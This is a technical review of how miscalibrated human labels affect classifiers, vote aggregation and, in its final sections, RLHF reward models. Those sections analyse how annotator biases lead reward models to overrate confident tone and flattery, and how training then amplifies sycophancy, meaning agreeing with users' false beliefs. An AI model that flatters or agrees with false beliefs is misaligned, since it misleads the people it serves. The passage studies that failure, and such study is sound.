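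Finally, the soft-label ensembles were already ahead before noise was added. Overall, noise hurt soft-label methods slightly more than hard-label ones, and de Vries and Thierens attribute the remaining lead largely to the better start. The higher final score still matters when choosing a method, but it isn't evidence that soft labels make a classifier more robust to miscalibration. The size of the lead is also hard to judge, because the paper plots the noisy results without testing their significance.

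### Physicians' confidence in UrinCheck

De Vries and Thierens then tried the same methods on UrinCheck, the urine cultures that medical experts had labelled with confidence scores. They used the 717 cultures with a urinalysis result, trained on between 5% and 80% of them, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

The best soft-label and hard-label ensembles had equal AUC against the experts' hard labels with three of the four base classifiers. The hard-label ensembles had a slightly higher AUC with the support vector machine. Training on 5% of the cultures (about 36) gave results close to those from 80%, so the task may be too easy to reveal differences between the methods.

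On TVD, the soft-label methods were clearly better, apart from a few combinations that had also done badly on the synthetic data. The paper describes the soft-label probabilities as better calibrated with respect to the experts' confidence. This means only that they were closer to the experts' confidence scores, which were used to train the soft-label methods but not the others. If the experts were overconfident, the closer match made the classifier more overconfident.

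The researchers also drew test labels at random from the soft labels, so that a culture marked "infection, 80% sure" had an 80% chance of counting as an infection. On these labels, two soft-label ensembles performed best with logistic regression and the decision tree. But drawing labels this way treats the experts' stated confidence as accurate, so it can't test their calibration either.

### Confidence skewed towards one class

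Shinoda and colleagues tested confidence that is too high or too low for one fixed class, a bias de Vries and Thierens didn't test. Their method trains only on members of that class. It uses each item twice, as a positive with weight 1 and as a negative with weight (1−q)/q, where q is the stated confidence. An item at 0.5 has equal weight as a positive and as a negative, while an item at 0.8 has a negative weight of only 0.25. Overstated confidence gives the negative copies too little weight, so the classifier labels too many items positive.

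The first experiment used two classes drawn from bell-shaped clusters, with the true confidence p raised to the power k. The classifier's boundary should then lie where p^k = 1/2. We can calculate the accuracy of that boundary for these clusters and compare it with the measured accuracy.

| k | Boundary on p | Expected accuracy, overlapping classes | Measured accuracy, overlapping classes | Measured accuracy, well-separated classes |
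|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 59% | 60.7% | 96.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 70% | 69.5% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 72% | 71.1% | 97.6% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 64% | 63.6% | 96.2% |
| Ordinary training with both classes | 0.50 | 76% | 75.9% | 98.1% |

The measured accuracies are within two percentage points of the expected ones, so the shifted boundary explains nearly all of the drop in accuracy. The same bias lowers accuracy by 15 points when the classes overlap but by less than two when they are well separated, because few items then lie near the boundary.

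To test a more realistic bias, Shinoda and colleagues computed confidence scores with a neural network trained on ten positives for every negative. They used small pictures of clothes, with T-shirts as the positive class, and CIFAR-10, with airplanes as the positive class. Averaged over the nine possible negative classes, accuracy on the clothes was 69% with skewed scores and 95% with unskewed ones. On CIFAR-10, it was 71% with skewed scores and 84% with unskewed ones. Ordinary training with both classes reached 92% on CIFAR-10, so some of the gap between 71% and 92% comes from training on positives alone.

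Accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on which class was compared with T-shirts. With skewed scores, accuracy was exactly 50% for pullovers, dresses and shirts, which is what a classifier gets by calling everything a T-shirt. It was 98% for sneakers, as good as with unskewed scores.

In a real-world test by Shinoda and colleagues, three experts watched videos of three men in a driving simulator and rated each man's sleepiness every minute from 1 ("not sleepy") to 5 ("very sleepy"). The researchers turned the ratings into a confidence that the driver was alert, and trained a classifier on heartbeat data from the alert minutes. It classified every test minute as alert. The researchers infer that the experts had missed signs of drowsiness.

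The confidence formula is enough to explain the result, though. A minute counted as alert if the median rating was below 3, so at least two of the three experts had given it a 1 or a 2. Its confidence was 1 minus one twelfth of the total points by which the three ratings exceeded 1. The lowest confidence an alert minute could get was therefore 0.5, from ratings of 2, 2 and 5. Every training item counted at least as much towards "alert" as towards "drowsy", so training never favoured predicting "drowsy". The scores were certainly skewed, but this would have happened however well the experts judged the drivers.

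### Real human errors

People's labeling errors depend on the item's content, unlike simulated noise, which follows a formula. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) compared the two using tweets in which both experts and crowd workers had marked each word's part of speech. They replaced up to 20% of the expert labels with either random flips (uniform or class-dependent) or the crowd workers' actual mistakes. They then trained the 2021 language model DeBERTa-v3 on each resulting dataset.

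Accuracy against the expert labels stayed high with random flips, even at the highest noise levels, but fell steadily as noise from the workers' mistakes increased. This is probably because similar words had misled the workers in similar ways, so the model learned the mistakes as if they were part of the task.

When the test labels contained the same kind of noise as the training labels, two training sets of different quality both gave a measured accuracy of 89.3%. In one, about 5% of the labels were wrong because they came from individual workers who disagreed with the experts, and the true accuracy was higher, at 92.8%. In the other, Chong and colleagues used the crowd's majority vote, which was wrong on about 20% of words, and the true accuracy was lower, at 82.0%.

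Later work on other text data supports the same conclusion. *AlleNoise* (2024) provides a data set with real labelling errors that experts had corrected. It reports that established methods for handling label noise failed on those errors but were very effective on synthetic noise in the same data. *NoiseBench* (2024) covers finding names of people, places and organisations in text. The original expert labels had an error share of 5.5%, compared with 36.6% for a majority vote of crowd workers. Even when the researchers used the right label wherever any worker had given it, the error share was 15.3%, because no worker had labelled the remaining items correctly.

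These experiments show that classifiers have more trouble learning from labels with human errors than from labels with random flips, but they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from miscalibration. The workers gave hard labels without reporting their confidence, and someone who misunderstands the instructions can make the same mistake every time without misjudging any probability. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes a trade-off in which random flips give researchers exact control over the noise but don't resemble annotators' errors, while data sets such as CIFAR-10H contain realistic human uncertainty that researchers can't adjust. To test the effect of miscalibration directly, researchers would need labels from real annotators whose distortion functions they had already measured.

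### Collapsing votes and ratings

Some miscalibration comes from the way a project processes its labels. Many data sets contain graded ratings, such as how offensive a comment is on a scale from 0 to 4. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) gives the example of five annotators who answer 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which makes the soft label 20% for 0, 60% for 1 and 20% for 2. These ratings average 1, but so would ratings of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 for another comment, which one annotator found as offensive as the scale allows. If the project instead labels each comment by whether most of its ratings are 2 or higher, both comments are labeled "no".

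*Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that collapsing ratings into an average or a yes-no label is itself a cause of miscalibrated classifiers. Across several subjective tasks, classifiers trained on the full distribution of ratings were better calibrated than those trained on the collapsed labels, predicted about as well or better, and needed much less correction after training.

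Ordinary log loss is a poor fit for training on the full distribution because it treats ratings as unrelated classes. If everyone answered 1, a prediction that puts some probability on 2 is penalized as much as one that puts the same amount on 4. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* uses losses that respect the order. One is the earth mover's distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn the prediction into the observed distribution. Another turns the five-point scale into four yes-no questions about whether the rating is above a given level.

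A classifier calibrated to majority votes can also pass the usual calibration test and still understate how much annotators disagree. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) study this problem in temperature scaling, a common correction that stretches or shrinks all of a classifier's probabilities by one fitted amount. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the understatement grows with the disagreement.

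### What human soft labels add

Keeping the annotators' votes should help a classifier if collapsing them does harm, but new annotators may also give better answers than the original labels, which alone would improve it. To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and colleagues used their relabelled digits to train the same networks on the original labels, on the new annotators' majority vote, which corrects labels without making them softer, and on the new soft labels.

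They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_c · ln(p_c/f_c), to measure how closely the classifier's probabilities matched the annotators', where p_c is the annotators' soft label for a class and f_c is the classifier's probability. It is zero for a perfect match and large when the classifier gives almost no probability to a class that people chose. The table gives results for LeNet, a small image network, on digits where the annotators disagreed. Accuracy is measured against the new majority vote.

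| Training labels | Handwritten digits: accuracy | KL divergence | Blended digits: accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| New majority vote | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| New soft labels | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |

On handwritten digits, relabelling alone didn't improve accuracy, while soft labels raised it by about three points. Soft labels had a larger effect on the probabilities, but only for disputed digits. Where the annotators agreed, soft labels and majority votes did about equally well. Networks trained on soft labels also gave more consistent results across training runs. Counting "unsure" as a full "yes" instead of half a "yes" made almost no difference to the results.

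*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) finds similar effects in other kinds of data. It compares soft labels with majority votes on sentence pairs, messages rated for politeness, and the more disputed CIFAR-10H pictures. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and didn't change significantly on the others. The paper reports an average fall of 32% in KL divergence, but its results show falls of 32% for the pictures, 13% for the sentence pairs and 16% for politeness, which average about 20%.

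Neither study shows how much of the benefit comes from what the annotators knew. A much cheaper method, label smoothing, moves the same small amount of probability from each item's hard label to the other classes. This can improve calibration without any information about which items are doubtful. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that soft-label studies have generally not included label smoothing as a comparison. An underextreme annotator also softens every label, so her labels might improve a classifier's calibration even if she was most doubtful about the wrong items.

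Some evidence suggests that the annotators' doubts carry information. In Pavlovic and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, when LeNet was trained on soft labels, its confidence had a correlation of −0.70 with the share of annotators who were unsure. When it was trained on majority votes, the correlation was −0.47. Uniform smoothing would not obviously produce that difference. But like the UrinCheck result, it measures agreement with the annotators, not whether they were right to be unsure.

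Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that agreement is the goal, arguing that where annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of something else. That seems right for politeness, where the share of people who find a message polite may be what a classifier should predict. It's less convincing for their photographs, because a blurry picture still shows only one animal even if viewers split 60–40 between cat and dog.

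## Does adding more annotators remove the error?

Averaging several labels per item, as projects often do to reduce error, cancels independent mistakes. But if every annotator distorts probabilities in the same way, the average keeps that distortion, no matter how many annotators there are.

### What averaging removes

Suppose each annotator reports g(p) plus an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The expected squared error of the average of m reports is

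(g(p) − p)² + s²/m

Adding annotators shrinks only the second term. For example, annotators with γ = 1 and δ = 1 turn a true probability of 0.4 into 0.644. If s is 0.15, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.29 with one annotator, 0.25 with five and 0.24 with a thousand. The error stops shrinking because the average converges to g(p), which is 0.644, instead of the true 0.4.

Random errors don't cancel completely either if annotators partly share them. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two annotators' errors, the standard deviation of the average error can't fall below about 55% of a single annotator's, however many annotators are added. Averaging about 3.3 annotators with independent errors would give the same reduction.

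The three kinds of error that Chew and colleagues distinguish need different remedies. Asking the same person again reduces only momentary lapses. Asking more people also averages out individual quirks, but not a tendency that most of them share. Neither method reduces the error from an item that misleads everybody.

Votes behave in a similar way. Let r be the chance that an annotator labels an item correctly, and suppose three annotators vote independently. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability r³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

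r³ + 3r²(1−r)

Subtracting r gives r(1−r)(2r−1), the gain from using three annotators instead of one. The gain is positive when r is above one half and negative when r is below it. Epping and colleagues use this calculation to explain how a crowd can do worse than its members.

| Chance that one annotator is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 7 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
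| 60% | 65% | 71% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% | 2% |

Whether adding annotators helps depends on how likely they are to label the particular item correctly, which their overall accuracy can hide. Suppose they are right 90% of the time on four fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the rest. One annotator gets 80% of all labels right, and a majority vote of seven gets about 86%. With hundreds of votes, accuracy falls back to 80%, because the majority is then right on nearly all the easier items and wrong on nearly all the others.

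Adding annotators doesn't remove the error if they all share the same miscalibration. If all the annotators have δ = 1 and choose the class they think likelier, they all give the less likely label to every item with a true probability between 0.27 and 0.5. The vote is unanimous, so the project can't use disagreement to spot these items.

### Why people miss rare things

The best-studied case of a shared error is the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 laboratory experiment on the effect by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when a target was present 50% of the time, 16% when it was present 10% of the time, and 30% when it was present 1% of the time.

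The effect also seems to occur in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a screening service's normal work over nine months. The share of cases with cancer rose from about 0.3% but was still only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, so those seven were visible.

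The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew the second was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients, which would have reduced the effect they found. But only one radiologist read each inserted case in the clinic, so we can't tell whether a second radiologist would have missed the same cancers.

#### Proposed causes

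People could miss rare targets because they see them less well or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Psychologists separate these explanations with signal detection theory, in which each image gives the observer an impression of how target-like it is. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from targets and non-targets, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how target-like an image must seem before the observer reports a target.

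Most of the evidence suggests that low prevalence shifts the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. At low prevalence the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter on average, while sensitivity didn't change reliably. The direction of the shift seems secure, but its size is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and usable data were available for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

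One leading account combines a stricter criterion with a second threshold for how long people search before giving up. Another account is that people make motor errors, pressing "absent" again before they can stop themselves because they have already pressed it dozens of times in a row. These motor errors could be fairly independent between annotators, so a vote might remove them. A stricter criterion, however, would affect everyone who works on the same stream of items.

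Feedback appears to teach people that criterion. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested 25 novices and 21 medical professionals on images of white blood cells, without telling them how common blasts were. When the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast if they were told after each image whether they were right. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly. One explanation is that people try to balance misses and false alarms. When blasts become rare, most of the mistakes that feedback reveals are false alarms, so people say "blast" less often.

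A bias learned on one set of images can carry over to the next. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed skin lesion judgments made by 803 participants on a commercial labelling app. A block of 80 images with few melanomas and full feedback made people less willing to call a lesion melanoma in their next block, however common melanomas were in it. The effect was as strong in the second half of that next block as in the first, and the time between blocks made no significant difference. Annotators who work independently can therefore acquire the same bias from the same project.

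There are exceptions. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became less willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, but novices became more willing. Without feedback, people sometimes widen a category when they see few examples of it, for instance by calling more purple dots "blue".

### When seven students did worse than one

Epping and colleagues asked whether pooling removes the prevalence effect. Their first study reanalyses data from a 2021 paper by Trueblood and colleagues. Students classified 300 images of white blood cells, half of which were blasts according to three specialists. In one experiment, 39 students worked through blocks in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were blasts. In the other, 57 students saw some blocks with 50% blasts and others with either 10% or 90%. The students knew the percentage before each block and got feedback only during practice.

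For each image and prevalence, the researchers drew seven students' answers at random, took the majority and repeated this 100 times. Like the individual students, the crowds had more misses when blasts were rare and more false alarms when blasts were common. Pooling reduced both errors in most conditions, but misses at 10% prevalence and false alarms at 90% rose as the crowd grew from one student to three, five and seven.

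At 10% prevalence, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts. If each student independently had that chance of missing each blast, a majority vote of seven would miss about 52.4%, so pooling should do little damage. The larger loss is that pooling brought no improvement. People in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also missed more than half of the rare targets, finding only 40% at 10% prevalence, compared with 58% at 50% prevalence. If seven such people erred independently, their majority vote would find 29% of the rare targets.

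Overall accuracy would barely reveal the problem. When 10% of the cells are blasts, missing half of them costs only five percentage points.

#### Is the strict criterion a mistake?

A perfectly calibrated annotator who had to give hard labels would also miss more blasts when they are rare. The same ambiguous cell is less likely to be a blast when blasts are rare, so "not a blast" is more often the better guess. Evans and colleagues say this response is probably adaptive in most natural settings.

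Signal detection theory lets us calculate how strict the criterion should be. If impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, the observer who makes the fewest errors moves the cut-off up from the midpoint between the two averages by

ln((1−π)/π) / d′

where π is the prevalence. With d′ = 2, she misses 16% of blasts when half the cells are blasts and 54% when a tenth are. Yet only 7% of her labels are wrong at the lower prevalence, compared with 16% if she had left the cut-off at the midpoint.

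With d′ = 1, she would miss 96% of the rare blasts under the same rule. An annotator with the same d′ who missed only 51% would be labeling cells as blasts when they had as little as a 16% chance of being blasts, so she would be overpredicting them despite missing half. A high miss rate is therefore compatible with the base-rate neglect that psychologists find in probability judgments, and we can't infer from it alone which way an annotator's probabilities are wrong.

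A majority vote can fail even when each voter is sensible. Suppose seven observers with d′ = 2 get independent impressions of each cell, and 10% of the cells are blasts. Combining their impressions properly would miss about 1% of the blasts, but the majority vote misses 59%, because each observer sets a cautious cut-off suited to working alone and the vote doesn't adjust for having seven independent impressions. Asking for probabilities preserves more of the evidence, and it lowered the crowd's miss rate at low prevalence in Epping and colleagues' later field experiment.

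### Averages that are too mild

Averaging probabilities also wastes evidence when annotators have separate information. Suppose half of all patients have an infection, and two physicians each see the result of a different test. Each test is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both physicians are perfectly calibrated, reporting 80% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one.

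When both tests are positive, each multiplies the odds of infection by four. The odds are then 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, but the physicians' estimates average 80%.

| Test results | Share of patients | Average report | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| One of each | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both negative | 34% | 20% | 6% |

The average is underextreme although neither physician is. Ranjan and Gneiting showed this for yes-no events in 2010. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives the size of the effect, which is twice the judges' average disagreement. We can check this here with squared error. If the average reports were calibrated, their mean squared error would be 0.189, but it is 0.131, a difference of 0.058. The physicians disagree on 32% of patients, and on those patients each is 0.3 from the average,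 so the mean squared disagreement is 0.32 × 0.09, or 0.029, which is half of that difference.

Han and Budescu summarize two reasons that Baron and colleagues gave in 2014 for why averaged probabilities are not extreme enough. First, random errors near the ends of the scale mostly move reports towards the middle, as with the inconsistent annotator whose reports for items at 90% averaged 87%. Second, a person who knows that she lacks some of the evidence gives a less extreme probability. Her caution is right given what she knows, but a group whose members together have most of the evidence should be less cautious.

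Vote shares can be too close to 50% for a related reason, as in the earlier example of 101 annotators who were each right 60% of the time.

#### When to push the average outwards

The usual remedy is to multiply the average's log-odds by a number above 1. In the two-physician example, multiplying by 2 turns 80% into 94% and 20% into 6%, which are exactly the right probabilities. Ranjan and Gneiting's alternative passes the average through the cumulative curve of a beta distribution. The average doesn't change when both of the curve's parameters are 1 (*Combining Predictive Distributions*, 2011). Setting both to 3 turns 80% into 94.2%.

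How far to push the average depends on what the judges know and how they report it. *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites work that found that the calibration of an average depends on the number of forecasts, how overconfident each one is, and how much they disagree. The table below shows why no fixed push is right for every pair of physicians. In each pair, both have seen a positive result, either from separate tests or from the same one, and the overextreme physicians double the log-odds.

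| Physicians | Evidence | Average report | True probability | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Separate tests | 80% | 94% | Push outwards |
| Calibrated | Same test | 80% | 80% | None |
| Overextreme | Separate tests | 94% | 94% | None |
| Overextreme | Same test | 94% | 80% | Pull inwards |

In the third row, two badly calibrated people produce a perfectly calibrated average. Correcting each physician first would make the average too mild again.

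Forecasting tournaments resemble the first row, since participants follow different news. Han and Budescu report that pushing outwards improved the pooled forecasts of more than 2,000 people in a geopolitical tournament, although some cases needed the reverse. Groups of experts needed a smaller push than other groups, and medians needed a smaller one than means. Han and Budescu also calculated the best multiplier in hindsight for each individual forecast in a European Central Bank survey of professional economists. The median multiplier was 0.91 for inflation and 0.73 for unemployment, so most of those forecasts needed pulling inwards, but it was 1.05 for economic growth.

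Annotators usually look at the same photograph or record, so their situation is closer to the rows with shared evidence. They can still add separate information if they notice different details or make independent slips, so pushing their combined estimate modestly towards 0 or 1 may sometimes help. There is little reason to do this when they share a habit of exaggerating, or when a split vote reflects an item that is ambiguous to everybody. If the aim is to predict how many people find a joke offensive, the vote share already estimates the answer, and pushing it outwards would make it less accurate.

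When a class is rare, pushing the average away from one half can even move it in the wrong direction. Suppose that only 10% of patients have an infection and both tests are positive. Each calibrated physician reports 31%, because her one result multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by four. The two results together make infection 64% likely. The average of 31% becomes the hard label "no infection", and doubling its log-odds moves it to 16%, further from the truth. The adjustment has to push the average away from the base rate instead. The correct combined log-odds are the sum of the two reports' log-odds minus the log-odds of the base rate.

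### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A simple vote gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed estimating each annotator's error rates and the true classes together. Their method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each annotator says "yes" to items presumed to be in the class and to items presumed to be outside it, uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item belongs to the class, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

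If an annotator says "yes" to a share b of members and a share a of non-members, her "yes" multiplies the odds of membership by b/a, and her "no" multiplies them by (1−b)/(1−a). If she says "yes" to 95% of members and 50% of non-members, her "yes" only roughly doubles the odds, but her "no" divides them by ten. The method can therefore capture one person's overprediction or underprediction in hard labels, but not overextremity or underextremity in stated confidence, because it never uses the confidence.

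Estimating error rates without known labels requires assumptions, which Hanada and Futami set out for two classes. Each annotator's errors must depend only on the true class, and annotators must err independently of each other given that class. One annotator is not enough, because frequent "yes" answers could mean that the class is common or that the annotator says "yes" too readily. Three informative annotators generally suffice. Two can suffice if the items fall into two groups and the class is more common in one than in the other. The rate at which each annotator says "yes" in each group gives four numbers, and the rate at which both say "yes" to the same item in each group gives two more. These six numbers are enough to solve for the four error rates and the class's share of each group.

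The model would fit the labels equally well with the class names swapped, so the researcher must also assume, for example, that a particular annotator answers "yes" more often for members than for non-members.

#### Which shared biases the method can find

Under these assumptions, the method can correct even a strict criterion that everyone shares. For example, seven annotators might err independently and have the rates from the visual search study at 10% prevalence, saying "yes" to 40% of targets and 0.4% of other displays. Each "yes" then multiplies the odds of a target by 100 and each "no" multiplies them by 0.6, so two "yes" votes out of seven make a target about 99% likely. Labeling a display as a target when at least two annotators say "yes" misses 16% of targets, compared with 71% for a majority vote, and raises almost no false alarms.

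Now suppose that all seven annotators see the same 40% of the targets and miss the rest. Each has the same hit rate as before, but they nearly always agree. The method would estimate that they hardly ever make mistakes and that only about 4% of displays contain a target. It would miss the same 60% of targets as a single annotator.

The method fails here because it attributes all agreement beyond chance to the true class. Annotators who make the same mistake also agree, which raises their estimated reliability. Miscalibrated annotators are likely to share mistakes because they err mostly on doubtful items and in the same direction. If seven annotators with δ = 1 all choose "infection" for records where it is 40% likely, their agreement can push the estimated probability of infection close to 100%.

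Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, tested how far misses repeat by showing people the same displays twice. The share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates if misses are random, and the smaller of the two rates if they are fully repeatable. The share was close to the product when people searched for a clearly visible T among Ls, but faint letters on a mottled background produced repeatable misses.

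The same comparison works for two annotators if the project knows where the targets are. If each annotator misses 20% of the targets and their errors are independent, both will miss the same 4%. If both miss the same 15% instead, accepting a "yes" from either annotator would reduce misses only from 20% to 15%.

Later models also account for the difficulty of each item. Chew and colleagues describe a 2009 model called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct label depends on the annotator's ability and the item's difficulty. For an annotator with positive ability, greater difficulty lowers that chance towards one half but never below it. GLAD can therefore represent a blurry cell that leaves annotators guessing, but not a blast cell that most competent annotators mistake for a normal one.

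## What happens to reward models trained on miscalibrated judgments?

The errors that annotators share, which no amount of voting removes, also reach language models. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use the choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, its reward. They then train the language model to write responses with high rewards. This last step makes label errors more serious than they are for a classifier, because training steers the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates. (None of this applies where a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on code.)

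### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(rA − rB)

rA and rB are the rewards of the two responses, and σ(t) = 1/(1+e^(−t)) turns log-odds into a probability. The difference in reward, rA − rB, is therefore the log-odds that an annotator prefers A. The probability of preferring A is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. Adding the same number to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the difference.

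Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible, which is the same as minimizing log loss. A flexible reward model therefore copies the annotators' probabilities just as a classifier does. If a share q of annotators prefer A to B, the fitted reward difference between A and B is logit q.

To call those probabilities miscalibrated, we need a true probability p. If annotators have to pick the factually correct answer, p is the chance that A is correct, given what they can see. If they have to predict which answer users will prefer, p is the share of users who prefer A.

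Most preference data record only which response each annotator chose, so q is the share of annotators who chose A, which can differ from how sure they were. If all of them chose A, the log-odds are infinite, though in practice training stops at a finite difference in reward.

### A distortion that is the same for every response

Suppose the annotators follow the linear-in-log-odds model, logit q = γ · logit p + δ. Under Bradley–Terry, logit p is the true reward difference, so the fitted difference becomes

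γ(rA − rB) + δ

If δ is zero, the distortion multiplies every reward by γ. Any positive γ preserves the ranking of responses, so the distortion doesn't affect best-of-N selection, in which a developer generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

The scale does matter when developers retrain the language model. They usually maximize the average reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, so λ sets the penalty for departing from it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem. In the notation used here, it is

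π*(y) = π0(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where π0(y) is the original model's probability of writing response y, π*(y) is the trained model's, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Replacing r with γr changes the exponent to γr/λ, which equals r/(λ/γ). Overextreme annotators with γ = 2 therefore have the same effect as a penalty half as large. For example, take two responses that the original model writes equally often, with true rewards one unit apart. With λ = 1, the trained model writes the better one 73% of the time if γ = 1, 88% if γ = 2, and 62% if γ = 0.5.

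Developers who tune λ by trial and error would probably compensate for a uniform γ without noticing, but a γ that varies is harder to compensate for. If annotators are overextreme about medical questions and underextreme about poems, the same λ lets the model drift further from its original behaviour on medicine than on poems. The reward model in *Labels have Human Values* (2026) allows for one kind of variation by learning a separate temperature, which plays a similar role to γ, for each group of annotators with shared values.

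A constant δ favours response A whatever A contains. If A is the response on the left of the screen, δ is a preference for the left position. A reward model scores each response without its position as an input, so if the project randomizes the order, the model learns from an average of the two positions. Suppose γ = 1, δ = 1 and one response is better by one unit. Annotators choose it 88% of the time when it is on the left and 50% of the time when it is on the right. The average is 69%, which gives a fitted difference of 0.80 instead of 1. Randomizing therefore leaves the rewards slightly compressed but doesn't favour either response. If the project instead always put one model's responses on the left, the reward model could learn to give that model's style a higher reward.

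### When overprediction follows a feature

The harmful case is a δ attached to something in the response, such as a confident tone, extra length or flattery. Write z = 1 for a response that sounds confident and z = 0 for one that doesn't. The annotators' log-odds are then

γ(rA − rB) + δ(zA − zB)

and the fitted reward of each response is γr + δz. The reward model has learned the confident tone as if it were worth δ units of quality. Randomizing the order doesn't help, because the tone stays with the response. Checking how well the model fits won't help either, since the biased rewards explain the choices perfectly.

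The harm also depends on γ, because a confident tone makes up for δ/γ units of true quality. With δ = 0.5, it makes up for a quarter of a unit when annotators have γ = 2 and a whole unit when they have γ = 0.5. Underextreme annotators do more harm here for the same reason that they moved a classifier's threshold further.

Training then multiplies the odds of a confident response by e^(δ/λ). Suppose half of the original model's responses sound confident and tone is unrelated to quality. With a modest bias of δ = 0.5, annotators choose the confident response in 62% of equally good pairs. After training, 62% of responses sound confident if λ = 1, 73% if λ = 0.5 and 99% if λ = 0.1.

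Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply similar reasoning to annotators under stress, who they suggest may favour responses that offer immediate comfort. In one of their illustrations, distressed annotators supply a fifth of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. For an evenly matched pair, this raises the probability that the comforting response is chosen from 0.50 to 0.53 and shifts the fitted reward difference by about 0.12. The odds of the comforting response then rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), which is 1.13 at λ = 1 and 3.3 at λ = 0.1.

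This is a calculation from values the paper calls illustrative, not a measurement. Most of the public evidence the paper cites on strain among annotators comes from content moderation, and little comes from preference ranking. As with other shared biases, adding annotators wouldn't remove the shift. Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

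#### How flattery can spread

Shapira and colleagues analyse sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let s be the share of the original model's responses that agree. Training changes that share by

s(1−s)(m1 − m0)/Z

where m1 is the average of e^(r/λ) over the agreeing responses, m0 is the same average over the correcting ones, and Z is the average over both. The factor s(1−s) means that training has almost nothing to amplify if the original model hardly ever agrees with the false belief.

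With light training, meaning a large λ, the direction depends on which group has the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' choices exactly, this depends on the annotators' average log-odds of preferring agreement to correction. The group that wins most comparisons can therefore have the lower average reward. Suppose annotators compare one correcting response with ten flattering ones. They prefer nine of the flattering responses to the correction 60% of the time each, but prefer the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. Flattery wins 54% of the comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the flattering responses have a slightly lower average reward than the correction.

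Random mistakes can reverse this result. If annotators flip 10% of their choices, the 60% becomes 58%, the 1% becomes about 11%, and the average log-odds rise to +0.08. The flips shrink large log-odds the most, so they mainly weaken the evidence against the absurd response. Errors can therefore bias a reward model towards flattery even when they favour neither response.

### Distortions that the rewards can't reproduce

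Reward differences in a Bradley–Terry model are additive, so if response A is one unit better than B and B is one unit better than C, A must be two units better than C. Multiplying all the log-odds by γ preserves this additivity, and no other kind of continuous distortion does so for every set of rewards. The table gives the annotators' log-odds for three responses with true rewards one unit apart.

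| Distortion | Neighbouring pair | Outer pair | Outer pair if the rewards added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| γ = 0.5, δ = 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sine underextremity, β = 0.3 | 0.33 | 1.26 | 0.66 |
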